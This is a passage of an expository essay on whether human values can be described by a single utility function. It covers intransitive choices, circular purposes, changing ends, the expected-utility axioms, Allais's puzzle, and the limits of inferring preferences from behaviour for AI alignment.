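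No transitive ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so each ranking agrees with at most two of these preferences. If a person's choices vary only because their ranking changes, the percentages of the time they choose A over B, B over C and C over A can total at most 200%. The adviser's total is exactly 200%, but someone who made the three choices 90%, 90% and 30% of the time would have a total of 210%, which changing rankings could not explain.

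With five gambles in a circle, the limit is 400%. The student described above had a total of 410%, but each percentage came from only 20 choices, so chance could account for the excess. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of the original eight students exceeded at least one such limit, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin, and another was borderline. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Only one student significantly exceeded the limits, in two of the three sets. In simulations, their test detected about 77% of a wide range of patterns that broke the limits, so it could have missed some real cases.

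This defence of transitivity does less to support the one-scale claim. The adviser weighed distance the same way every day, and only her location changed. The gambles stayed the same, so a student who put the prize first on one trial and the chance of winning first on the next was settling the same conflict in two ways. But the gambles were close in value, so this wavering is weak evidence against a single scale.

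Later work has found better evidence of circles. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed the original experiment and four repetitions, covering 116 people. They tested models in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. They found strong evidence against both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings for three of the original eight students, and only against a single ranking for another three. Across the studies, they also used some of people's choices to predict whose other choices would form circles. A model that produces circles fitted best for about two thirds of the people they picked out.

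Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used decision times to test whether circles come from wavering. People usually take longer over close decisions and are less consistent about them, so if wavering caused the circles, most should include at least one slow choice. But every choice was fast in about 54% of the circles in one earlier dataset and about 90% in another. The researchers also developed a stricter test, meant to rule out any combination of transitive preferences and random variation, including preferences that change between occasions. They still found circles in both datasets.

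People often accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance, several times over, and then gave up a much better chance for a much larger prize. The cycle ran in the opposite direction in the 1969 experiment, but in both cases the final choice contradicted the series of small trades.

Some people therefore probably do have circular preferences among carefully spaced gambles. Their final ends may still share a common scale, since the students may have wanted only money from the gambles and misjudged their value as means to it. To test final ends, researchers would need to look for similar circular preferences among things people want for their own sake, such as friendship, knowledge and comfort.

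### Health for work, work for money, money for health

Purposes can also run in a circle. A man may want to be healthy so that he can work, to work so that he can earn money, and to have money so that he can stay healthy. He wants each thing for the sake of the next, whereas someone with circular preferences wants each thing less than the next. In the gamble experiments, nobody wanted gamble a for the sake of gamble b.

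With the value equation from the first section, we can check whether such a circle makes sense. Suppose health gives a reward of 1 each time round, work and money give none of their own, and γ is 0.9. Then

V(health) = 1 + 0.9 × V(work)

V(work) = 0.9 × V(money)

V(money) = 0.9 × V(health)

Substituting the last two equations into the first gives V(health) = 1 + 0.729 × V(health), so health has a value of 1/0.271, or 3.69. Money has a value of 3.32 and work 2.99. Being healthy now contributes 1 to health's value, and the later health it helps to bring about contributes 2.69. Health is a means to itself, which contradicts the no-loops claim, but the values are still coherent. They form an ordinary ranking of health, then money, then work.

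Transmission also holds. If money could no longer buy health, the values of money and work would fall to 0, but health would keep its value of 1.

If the man doesn't care about health in itself, the 1 drops out, leaving V(health) = 0.729 × V(health). The only solution is 0, so work and money are also worth nothing, as in any circle without reward. Termination therefore holds in a weaker form, in which a chain of purposes need not stop but has to pass through something the person wants for itself.

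A person could still go round an empty circle for some time. Suppose he mistakenly gives health, work and money a value of 5 each. With γ at 0.9, the prediction error at every step is 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, so experience gradually corrects the mistake. If he did not discount the future at all, γ would be 1 and the error would be 5 − 5 = 0. He would never discover that the circle gave him nothing, because each item would lead to another that seemed just as valuable.

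Watching someone go round the circle does not show which item he values for itself. If the reward came from work instead of health, the values would be 3.69 for work, 3.32 for health and 2.99 for money, but the man might live in exactly the same way. To find out, one would have to break the circle and see what he still wanted. If he lost interest in his health once he could no longer work, he probably wanted it only for the sake of his work.

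Such circles may explain some of the answers in laddering interviews, where people who said A was a means to B also tended to say B was a means to A. For instance, good sleep can make someone less anxious, and being less anxious can help them sleep. Both answers can be true, and the person may want one or both of these things for their own sake.

### When control moves between brain systems

In McCulloch's network, the circuits control one another in a circle, which makes the animal's preferences circular. But the employer's hiring rule produces circular preferences without any circle of control, since one person applies the same rule throughout. Control can also shift between parts of the brain without making the person's preferences circular.

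In *Heterarchical reinforcement-learning model for integration of multiple cortico-striatal loops*, Haruno and Kawato (2006) describe a shift of this kind. They thought it unrealistic to design a strict hierarchy for real-world problems, with fixed rules for how higher levels give subgoals to lower ones. Their model has two learning systems. One, based on the caudate (part of the striatum) and the prefrontal cortex, quickly learns roughly which situations lead to reward. The other, based on the putamen (another part of the striatum) and the motor areas, slowly learns the value of detailed movements. For example, someone learning to use chopsticks may soon know that a piece of food is almost within reach, but take much longer to learn which finger movements will pick it up.

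The rough system learns from ordinary prediction errors. The detailed system learns from an error that mixes the two systems' estimates:

error = r(now) + γ[εV_rough(next) + (1 − ε)V_detailed(next)] − V_detailed(now)

The weight ε (epsilon) starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the detailed system's errors shrink. Suppose there is no immediate reward and γ is 0.9. The rough system gives the next state a value of 0.8, while the detailed system gives it 0.2 and gives the present state 0.1. When ε is 1, the error is 0.72 − 0.1 = 0.62, so the detailed system learns a lot from the rough one. When ε is 0, the error is 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.08, and the detailed system learns from its own estimates.

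Haruno and Kawato note that the early stage looks much like a hierarchy, because the rough system can be thought of as giving the detailed one a subgoal. This influence later fades until the detailed system no longer depends on the rough one, so the model has no permanent top. It isn't a full circle, though, because the rough system learns independently in this version of the model, without guidance from the detailed one. They report that brain scans showed different circuits were active, as the model suggests, although correlations with brain activity cannot by themselves show that one system was teaching another.

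Both systems learn from the same reward, r(now), so the model combines a heterarchy of control with a single scale of value. If the brain works like this, it counts against the idea that one part of the brain always controls the others, but not against the idea that a person has a few final ends.

### Ends that change along the way

The American philosopher John Dewey made a more basic objection to the hierarchy view. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that people form an end to deal with a present difficulty, judge it partly by what it would take to reach it, and revise it as they learn more, rather than settling it before they look for means. Anything they achieve has further consequences, so it also becomes a means.

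Dewey used a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, then keep burning down houses to get more. He thought the story was absurd because nobody can sensibly decide what roast pork is worth without considering how they will get it.

A defender of the hierarchy view can explain the absurdity without supposing that any end has changed, because the villagers also want somewhere to live. If they value a roast pig at 5 and a house at 100, they should not start the fire, even if they like pork as much as ever.

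Other cases fit Dewey's view better. Suppose a student gives up her plan to become a surgeon because the training would take her far from her family. If she takes up the plan again when a hospital near home offers her a place, only the distance had put her off. If she turns the place down because surgery no longer appeals to her, learning what the means involved may have changed the end.

In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), the philosopher Henry Richardson explained how people can reason about such changes. An important step is to make a vague end more specific. A scientist with young children may find that her aims of doing good research and being a good mother constantly conflict. She might decide that good research, for her, means a few careful studies rather than a large laboratory. She can defend this decision by how well it fits her other aims and convictions, without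 first working out how much research is worth an hour with her children. On Richardson's account, people can therefore settle some conflicts rationally without measuring the ends on a common scale.

The obvious reply to both philosophers is that a changed end is still an end. Once the scientist has decided on a few careful studies, that aim gives her means their worth and can end her chain of purposes. Termination and transmission still hold, but stability is harder to defend if she now wants something different. She may always have wanted research that left time for her children and only now put this into words. If so, we would expect her to have turned down chances to run a large laboratory before she could say why.

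## What the findings mean for describing values by a utility function

Dewey and Richardson thought that people partly work out what they want while pursuing it. Decision theorists usually start with a person who already has preferences and describe them by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options the person prefers. This is useful because we can infer from the function what the person would choose in situations nobody has observed. But such a function exists only if the preferences satisfy certain conditions, and the evidence about conflict, context and choice suggests that people's preferences sometimes don't.

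### Four conditions on preferences

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions that preferences must meet for a utility function to describe choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015, revised 2025) lists four. *Completeness* requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. *Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. If there are finitely many options, these two conditions are enough to give each option a number. But the numbers record only the order, so a woman's three possible Saturdays could equally be scored 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 300.

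Preferences between gambles show how far apart the options are in utility. Suppose someone would rather sail than garden, and rather garden than work. Give working a utility of 0 and sailing a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between gardening and a gamble with a 60% chance of sailing and a 40% chance of working, then gardening has a utility of 0.6. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice of zero on a thermometer.

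The other two conditions make this method work. *Continuity* requires that there is always some chance of sailing that leaves her indifferent in this way. *Independence* requires her ranking of two options to stay the same when the same chance of a third is mixed into both. If she prefers sailing to gardening, she should also prefer a coin toss between sailing and working to one between gardening and working. Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

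These conditions concern which option a person prefers, not why. So whether someone's purposes form a hierarchy is a separate question from whether a utility function describes their preferences.

### A tangle with numbers and a tidy order without them

The man who wanted health for the sake of work, work for money and money for health had circular purposes, but his three values still formed an ordinary ranking. Allport's banker could keep acquiring final ends all his life without breaking any of the four conditions, as long as he could compare those ends.

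Suppose a woman wants only food and company, each for its own sake, and ranks them lexicographically, so that she always prefers more food and considers company only when the amounts of food are equal. Her motives are simple, but the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function can describe her preferences if the amounts of food and company vary continuously.

To see why, suppose she did have one. For every amount of food, having some company must score higher than having none, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Since more food always wins, the gap for a larger amount of food lies entirely above the gap for a smaller amount. Every gap contains at least one fraction, and the gaps never overlap, so there would have to be a different fraction for every possible amount of food. But a numbered list can include every fraction, and no numbered list can include every point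 on a continuous scale, so there are too few fractions for each amount to have its own.

An observer who has seen a thousand of a person's choices cannot tell whether she gives food absolute priority over company or just a very large weight. If food and company come in whole units from 0 to 9, the formula 10 × food + company exactly reproduces the ranking of someone who gives food absolute priority. Three units of food with no company score 30, and two units of food with nine of company score only 29. For any finite set of options, a large enough weight on food will do the same.

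Gambles narrow the possibilities. Suppose she has two units of food and no company, and is offered a gamble in which she either gains a unit of company or loses a unit of food. If food weighs *w* times as much as company, she should accept whenever the chance of losing is below 1/(*w* + 1), which is 1 in 11 for a weight of 10. If she refuses a chance of 1 in 1,000, food must weigh at least 999 times as much as company. With a lexicographic order that puts food first, she would refuse every chance, however small, which breaks the continuity condition, but no finite series of refusals could prove that she would refuse them all.

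People sometimes claim to give one value an absolute priority over another that their choices may not reflect. Many would say that no chance of death is worth taking for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the tiny chance of being killed by a car.

### Which findings threaten which condition

| Finding | What it puts in doubt |
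|---|---|
| People torn between goals that seem too different to compare | Completeness |
| Choices among closely spaced gambles that run in a circle | Transitivity |
| An absolute priority for food, if anyone has one | Continuity |
| Caution that appears only when a sure prize is on offer | Independence |
| Rats that fear the shock more near the food, students who may help more after reading a parable | One ranking for every situation |
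| Means that become ends, children who lose interest in drawing | One ranking over time |
| Opinions that shift towards an answer the person never gave | A ranking that exists before anyone asks |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern do not list the last three assumptions, but anyone who describes a person with a single utility function takes them for granted.

Whether conflict makes preferences incomplete depends on what "prefer" means. If preferring something just means choosing it, preferences are always complete, because a person who hesitates has chosen to wait. Most philosophers treat preference as a judgement that explains choices, and a person may have no such judgement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security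 but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good.

One can test for this by improving one option slightly. If the two countries were equal for her, an extra $100 a year in one of them would lead her to choose it. If she still can't choose, her preferences are incomplete, and no single set of numbers can represent them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experimental studies, from 2019 and 2023, as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

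Circular choices are the clearest violation of what a utility function requires, but they may matter little in practice. Tversky's five gambles differed in average winnings by at most 37 cents, so a utility function that got his students' choices among them wrong could still predict most of the students' larger decisions.

Changing ends need not violate any of the four conditions, since a person can meet them all today and again next year with a different ranking. The difficulty is in planning for the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the story of Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and sail home but knows that their song will make him want to stay. Suppose he now gives a utility of 10 to sailing home unbound, 7 to sailing home tied to the mast and 0 to staying with the sirens. If he ignores his future change of mind, he sails unbound, stays with the sirens and gets 0,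 when he could have had himself tied up and got 7. A utility function can handle a change he foresees, provided he has already decided whether his present or later preferences count. It is less clear which should count for the reluctant mother in Allport's example, who would have planned one life before she loved her son and another afterwards.

The altered political answers raise a more basic problem, because the researchers had helped to create the preferences of participants whose opinions shifted, even if those preferences were consistent a week later. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic argue that people often construct a preference when asked for one. In 1971 he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a poor chance of a large one. Many chose the safer bet and then set a higher selling price on the riskier one.

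If a person would sell a safer bet for $4 and a riskier one for $6, but picks the safer one when offered both, the prices and the choice imply opposite rankings. One explanation is that the person ranks bets differently when naming a price, because doing so draws attention to the size of the prize. A utility function fitted to the choices would then predict the wrong prices, and researchers would have to decide whether to measure a bet's value by choices or by prices.

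### Describing the outcomes more finely

When a person's choices don't fit a utility function, decision theorists often describe the options in more detail, much as one can treat drawing for fun and drawing for a certificate as two activities. The best-known case is a puzzle the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a person draws one of a hundred tickets.

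| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer B to A because B is certain, but prefer C to D because both are risky anyway. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $2,400 a utility of 1, preferring B means that $2,500 has a utility below about 1.03, and preferring C means that it has a utility above that, so no single utility for $2,500 fits both preferences. Tickets 35 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so independence requires people to ignore them. Without those tickets, A is the same lottery as C, and B is the same as D.

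But someone who wins nothing in lottery A has turned down a certain $2,400, and may regret it. Suppose $2,500 is worth 1.04 and a regretted $0 is worth −0.5. Lottery A is then worth 0.998, just below the 1 for B, and C is worth 0.343, just above the 0.34 for D, so the choices now fit a utility function.

But redescribing the options can make any choices consistent. If Tversky's gamble a counts as a different option when paired with gamble b than when paired with gamble e, his students' preferences are no longer circular, but we also cannot predict their next choice. Regret is a better explanation than this only if the same value of −0.5 also predicts how the person treats other risks that come with a sure alternative.

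Finer descriptions of outcomes can be worthwhile, as in the case of hunger. Gershman notes that a theorist can treat hunger as part of the situation rather than part of the agent, so that a meal for a hungry man and a meal for a full one become two outcomes, each with a fixed reward. Researchers can measure how long the man has gone without food, and can use the same two rewards the next day. They have no comparable measure of whether a child sees drawing as fun or as a way to win a certificate.

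Sometimes a utility function has to cover a whole history. Gershman cites experiments in which people preferred payments that rose over time, even when the total was lower. Such a person might choose wages of 10, 11 and 12 over wages of 13, 12 and 11, although the falling wages bring more money and bring it sooner. If more money is always better, giving each wage a fixed reward and adding up the rewards with the usual discounting can't explain this choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point about keeping a promise, which depends on what happened earlier. A utility function over entire histories can represent these preferences, but with no restriction on its form, it is too easy to fit to any behavior. If a man buys ten apples and then two oranges, for example, one such function assigns a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other.

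Theorists have responded to this problem in two ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some restrict what may count as a difference between outcomes, for instance by requiring a description that is simple as well as accurate. Others accept that expected utility theory rules nothing out, and use it to organise what we know about a person's beliefs and desires. On the second view, the theory cannot be tested, so it cannot be used to show that people weigh their ends consistently.

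### What a shopping trip can and cannot reveal

Even a utility function that predicts every choice may not show which things a person wants for themselves. For example, two people at home might each give food a reward of 1, while one gives shopping a reward of 0 and the other, who enjoys it, gives it 0.3. The shop is one step away, the food is one step further, and rewards are discounted by a factor γ of 0.9 per step. The trip is worth 0.9 × (0 + 0.9) = 0.81 to the first person and 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.9) = 1.08 to the second. As long as the shop is the only way to get food, both go, so an observer can't tell from their choices that one of them enjoys shopping.

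Now suppose that food is available at home in one step.

| | Going to the shop | Eating at home | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping worth 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | Stays at home |
| Shopping worth 0.3 | 1.08 | 0.9 | Still goes |

This is Aristotle's test again, since the change takes away what shopping was good for. The test can miss a weak liking, because only a person whose liking for shopping exceeds 0.1 will make the longer trip. Someone whose liking is 0.05 stays at home, just like the person who doesn't care for shopping. Moving the food at home further away would reveal the weaker liking.

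Some differences would never come out, however cleverly the observer rearranged things. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a certain kind of extra reward leaves the best course of action unchanged in every environment. The extra reward for a move is

γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

Here Φ (phi) is any number attached to a place. Let Φ be 0.5 for the shop and 0 for home and food. Going to the shop then brings an extra 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and leaving it for the food brings an extra −0.5. After one step of discounting, the −0.5 counts as −0.45, and the two cancel. Staying in the shop wouldn't help either, because each step there brings an extra −0.05, and over an endless stay these amounts, once discounted, also cancel the 0.45 from arriving.

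A person who feels a thrill on entering shops and a matching let-down on leaving them will therefore behave exactly like someone who feels neither. The first person arguably wants something from shops that the second doesn't, but their choices could not reveal this difference.

This result depends on attaching rewards to moves between places. If rewards belong to the places or actions themselves, observers can learn more about them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain that someone who could watch ideal choices in every possible arrangement of the world would recover all the rewards except for their zero point and unit, but real people do not make ideal choices.

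### Ends behind imperfect choices

Armstrong and Mindermann considered machines that learn what people want by watching them. They modelled a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into actions and accounts for all the person's mistakes. The difficulty is that different pairs can produce the same behaviour. For example, more than one pair could explain why a man keeps going to the shop when he has food at home.

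| What he finds rewarding | How he plans |
|---|---|
| Food and shopping | Well |
| Food alone | From habit, without looking in the cupboard |
| Nothing | He goes to the shop whatever the rewards are |
| Staying away from food and shops | As badly as possible, always choosing the worst action |

For any reward function, some planner turns it into exactly what a person does. More observation would not show which reward function is the person's, because this holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

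Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that choosing the simplest favours the wrong explanations. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour. "He finds it rewarding to do whatever he does" adds almost nothing to that. Reversing every reward in a sensible explanation, and having him pursue the reversed rewards as badly as he can, also adds very little. A sensible explanation has to contain more, such as the strength of each of his biases. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, so a full account would have to include the size of both effects.

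The argument is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the computer language, and nobody has written out the sensible explanation to measure its length. But it shows that behaviour and a preference for simplicity are not enough to work out what people want. An observer must also make assumptions about how people's choices relate to what they want, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They think people must share some of these, because people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

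The usual assumption in machine learning is that people choose well apart from random errors. In the formula that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of c)

When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β rises, they choose the best option more reliably. Suppose β is 10, and a man with food at home goes to the shop on 86% of days. The formula then puts the value of going to the shop 0.18 above that of eating at home, which implies a reward of 0.3 for shopping. If he goes out of habit, this inference is wrong, and seeing more days of the same habit will only make the observer more confident in it. Researchers have therefore built specific kinds of human error into their models. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work by Cundy and Filan (2018) that allows for errors due to hierarchical planning, as when someone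 starts a routine and continues without reconsidering it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a more general assumption called resource rationality. On this view, many apparent errors are sensible uses of limited time and computing power, and habits save the effort of planning. They suggest that this assumption may solve the problem of choosing between explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of the idea and doubted that it would work in practice. They objected that it requires human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, when in fact the two differ.

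Their objection seems to apply more to explaining where biases came from than to interpreting a shopper who is short of time. Resource rationality is also the kind of normative assumption they were asking for. It rules out the man who always chooses the worst action by assuming that people use their limited resources to get what they want. Limited computing power alone would not rule him out, because finding the worst action takes as much work as finding the best.

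Most researchers who run experiments on motivation also assume, without saying so, that their subjects are good at getting what they want. Researchers who made rats ill after giving them sugar water concluded that the rats no longer wanted it. They did not consider whether the rats wanted it as much as ever but had become bad at getting it. Their conclusion was surely right, but the rats' behaviour alone could not establish it.

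### Keeping several values apart

An experimenter can decide what earns points in a game, but nobody gives an animal its reward function. In *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield address this problem by discussing theories in which an animal tracks its present and desired states on several dimensions and acts to reduce the distance between them.

Suppose a man has 2 units of food and 9 of company, and his target for each is 10. His straight-line distance from the target is √(8² + 1²) = 8.06. Another unit of food would bring him 0.99 closer, and another unit of company only 0.06. The reward of a meal changes during the day while his targets stay the same, so this model, like the logarithmic formula, can explain a starving man's obsession with food without ranking food above company. It still puts both on one scale, the distance to the target, and so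 assumes that a unit of hunger matters as much as a unit of loneliness.

Other theorists drop the single scale and describe a woman whose preferences have gaps by a set of utility functions, each a possible way of making up her mind. In the choice between two countries, suppose home scores 9 for freedom and 3 for income, while the other country scores 2 and 8. She thinks freedom deserves between 30% and 70% of the weight but can't be more exact.

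| Weight on freedom | Home | Abroad | Abroad, with income raised to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.8 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

The two weights rank the countries in opposite orders both before and after the rise in income, which reproduces her reaction to the extra $100. Her preferences are incomplete but not chaotic, since she would always take the higher income abroad over the lower one. To choose between the countries, she needs a further rule. A cautious rule compares the worst scores, 4.8 for home and 3.8 for abroad, and would have her stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a rule arguably much too cautious, because it ignores all the other possible scores.

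*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives an ordered list of expected utilities, rather than a single number, for someone with absolute priorities. Such a person compares options by the first item and moves to the second only if the first items are equal. Some philosophers have recently defended such a theory for decisions about catastrophes. Stefánsson (2024), as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that it makes people far too sensitive to trivial differences, because the slightest difference in the first item would outweigh any difference in the rest.

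Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model with three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each value that seems relevant, such as freedom or security. The person then tries to trade these values off in a way that suits the context, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, the person decides using whatever ranking has emerged. People may skip stages in decisions they have practised. Unlike a fixed utility function, the model allows for conflict, context and preferences that people construct as they go.

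The model may be too flexible. If people can trade off values differently in every context, it can fit any set of choices, just as a utility function can when theorists are free to redescribe the outcomes. To test the model, researchers would have to say beforehand how a change of context should alter the trade-off. They could, for instance, ask the hurried seminarians how they weighed punctuality against kindness in one situation and use the answer to predict what they would do in another. The model also requires people to apply the values in the first stage, but the values they mention afterwards may not be the ones they applied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that reasons can justify an action even if they did not cause it. That may be enough to decide how to treat somebody, but it doesn't settle whether the ends came before the action.

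They are mainly concerned with AI systems that learn a reward function from human preferences. They think this is suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. They argue that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow standards that fit its role and that the people affected have agreed on.

### Utility as a summary and as an ideal

Many decision theorists would accept much of this criticism, because they never thought that utilities were quantities in people's minds. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains that if a person's preferences meet the theorems' conditions, one *can* represent the person as having numerical desires. On this view the function summarizes a person's preferences, and it can do so accurately even if a shopper is wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings.

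Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces philosophers' interest in the subject to two questions: how one ought to act, and what people's actions reveal about their minds. The experiments bear mainly on the second. They don't refute the view that preferences *ought* to be transitive, because someone who holds it can regard the circular choices of Tversky's students as mistakes. One of the students explained his own circular choices that way.

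But people do not always endorse the ideal when somebody explains it to them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky asked people what it would be rational to do in Allais's puzzle. Their answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If reflection does not lead people to the same answer, it is hard to say that a utility function describes what they would want after thinking more carefully.

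How well a utility function summarizes a person's values probably depends on the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts choosing between investment portfolios with choosing between teaching two more people to read and enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. A utility function may be a good approximation for portfolios because people trade risk against return every day, but few people have ever had to trade literacy against long life. Researchers could measure the difference by fitting a utility function to half of a person's choices of each kind and seeing how many of the other half it predicts.
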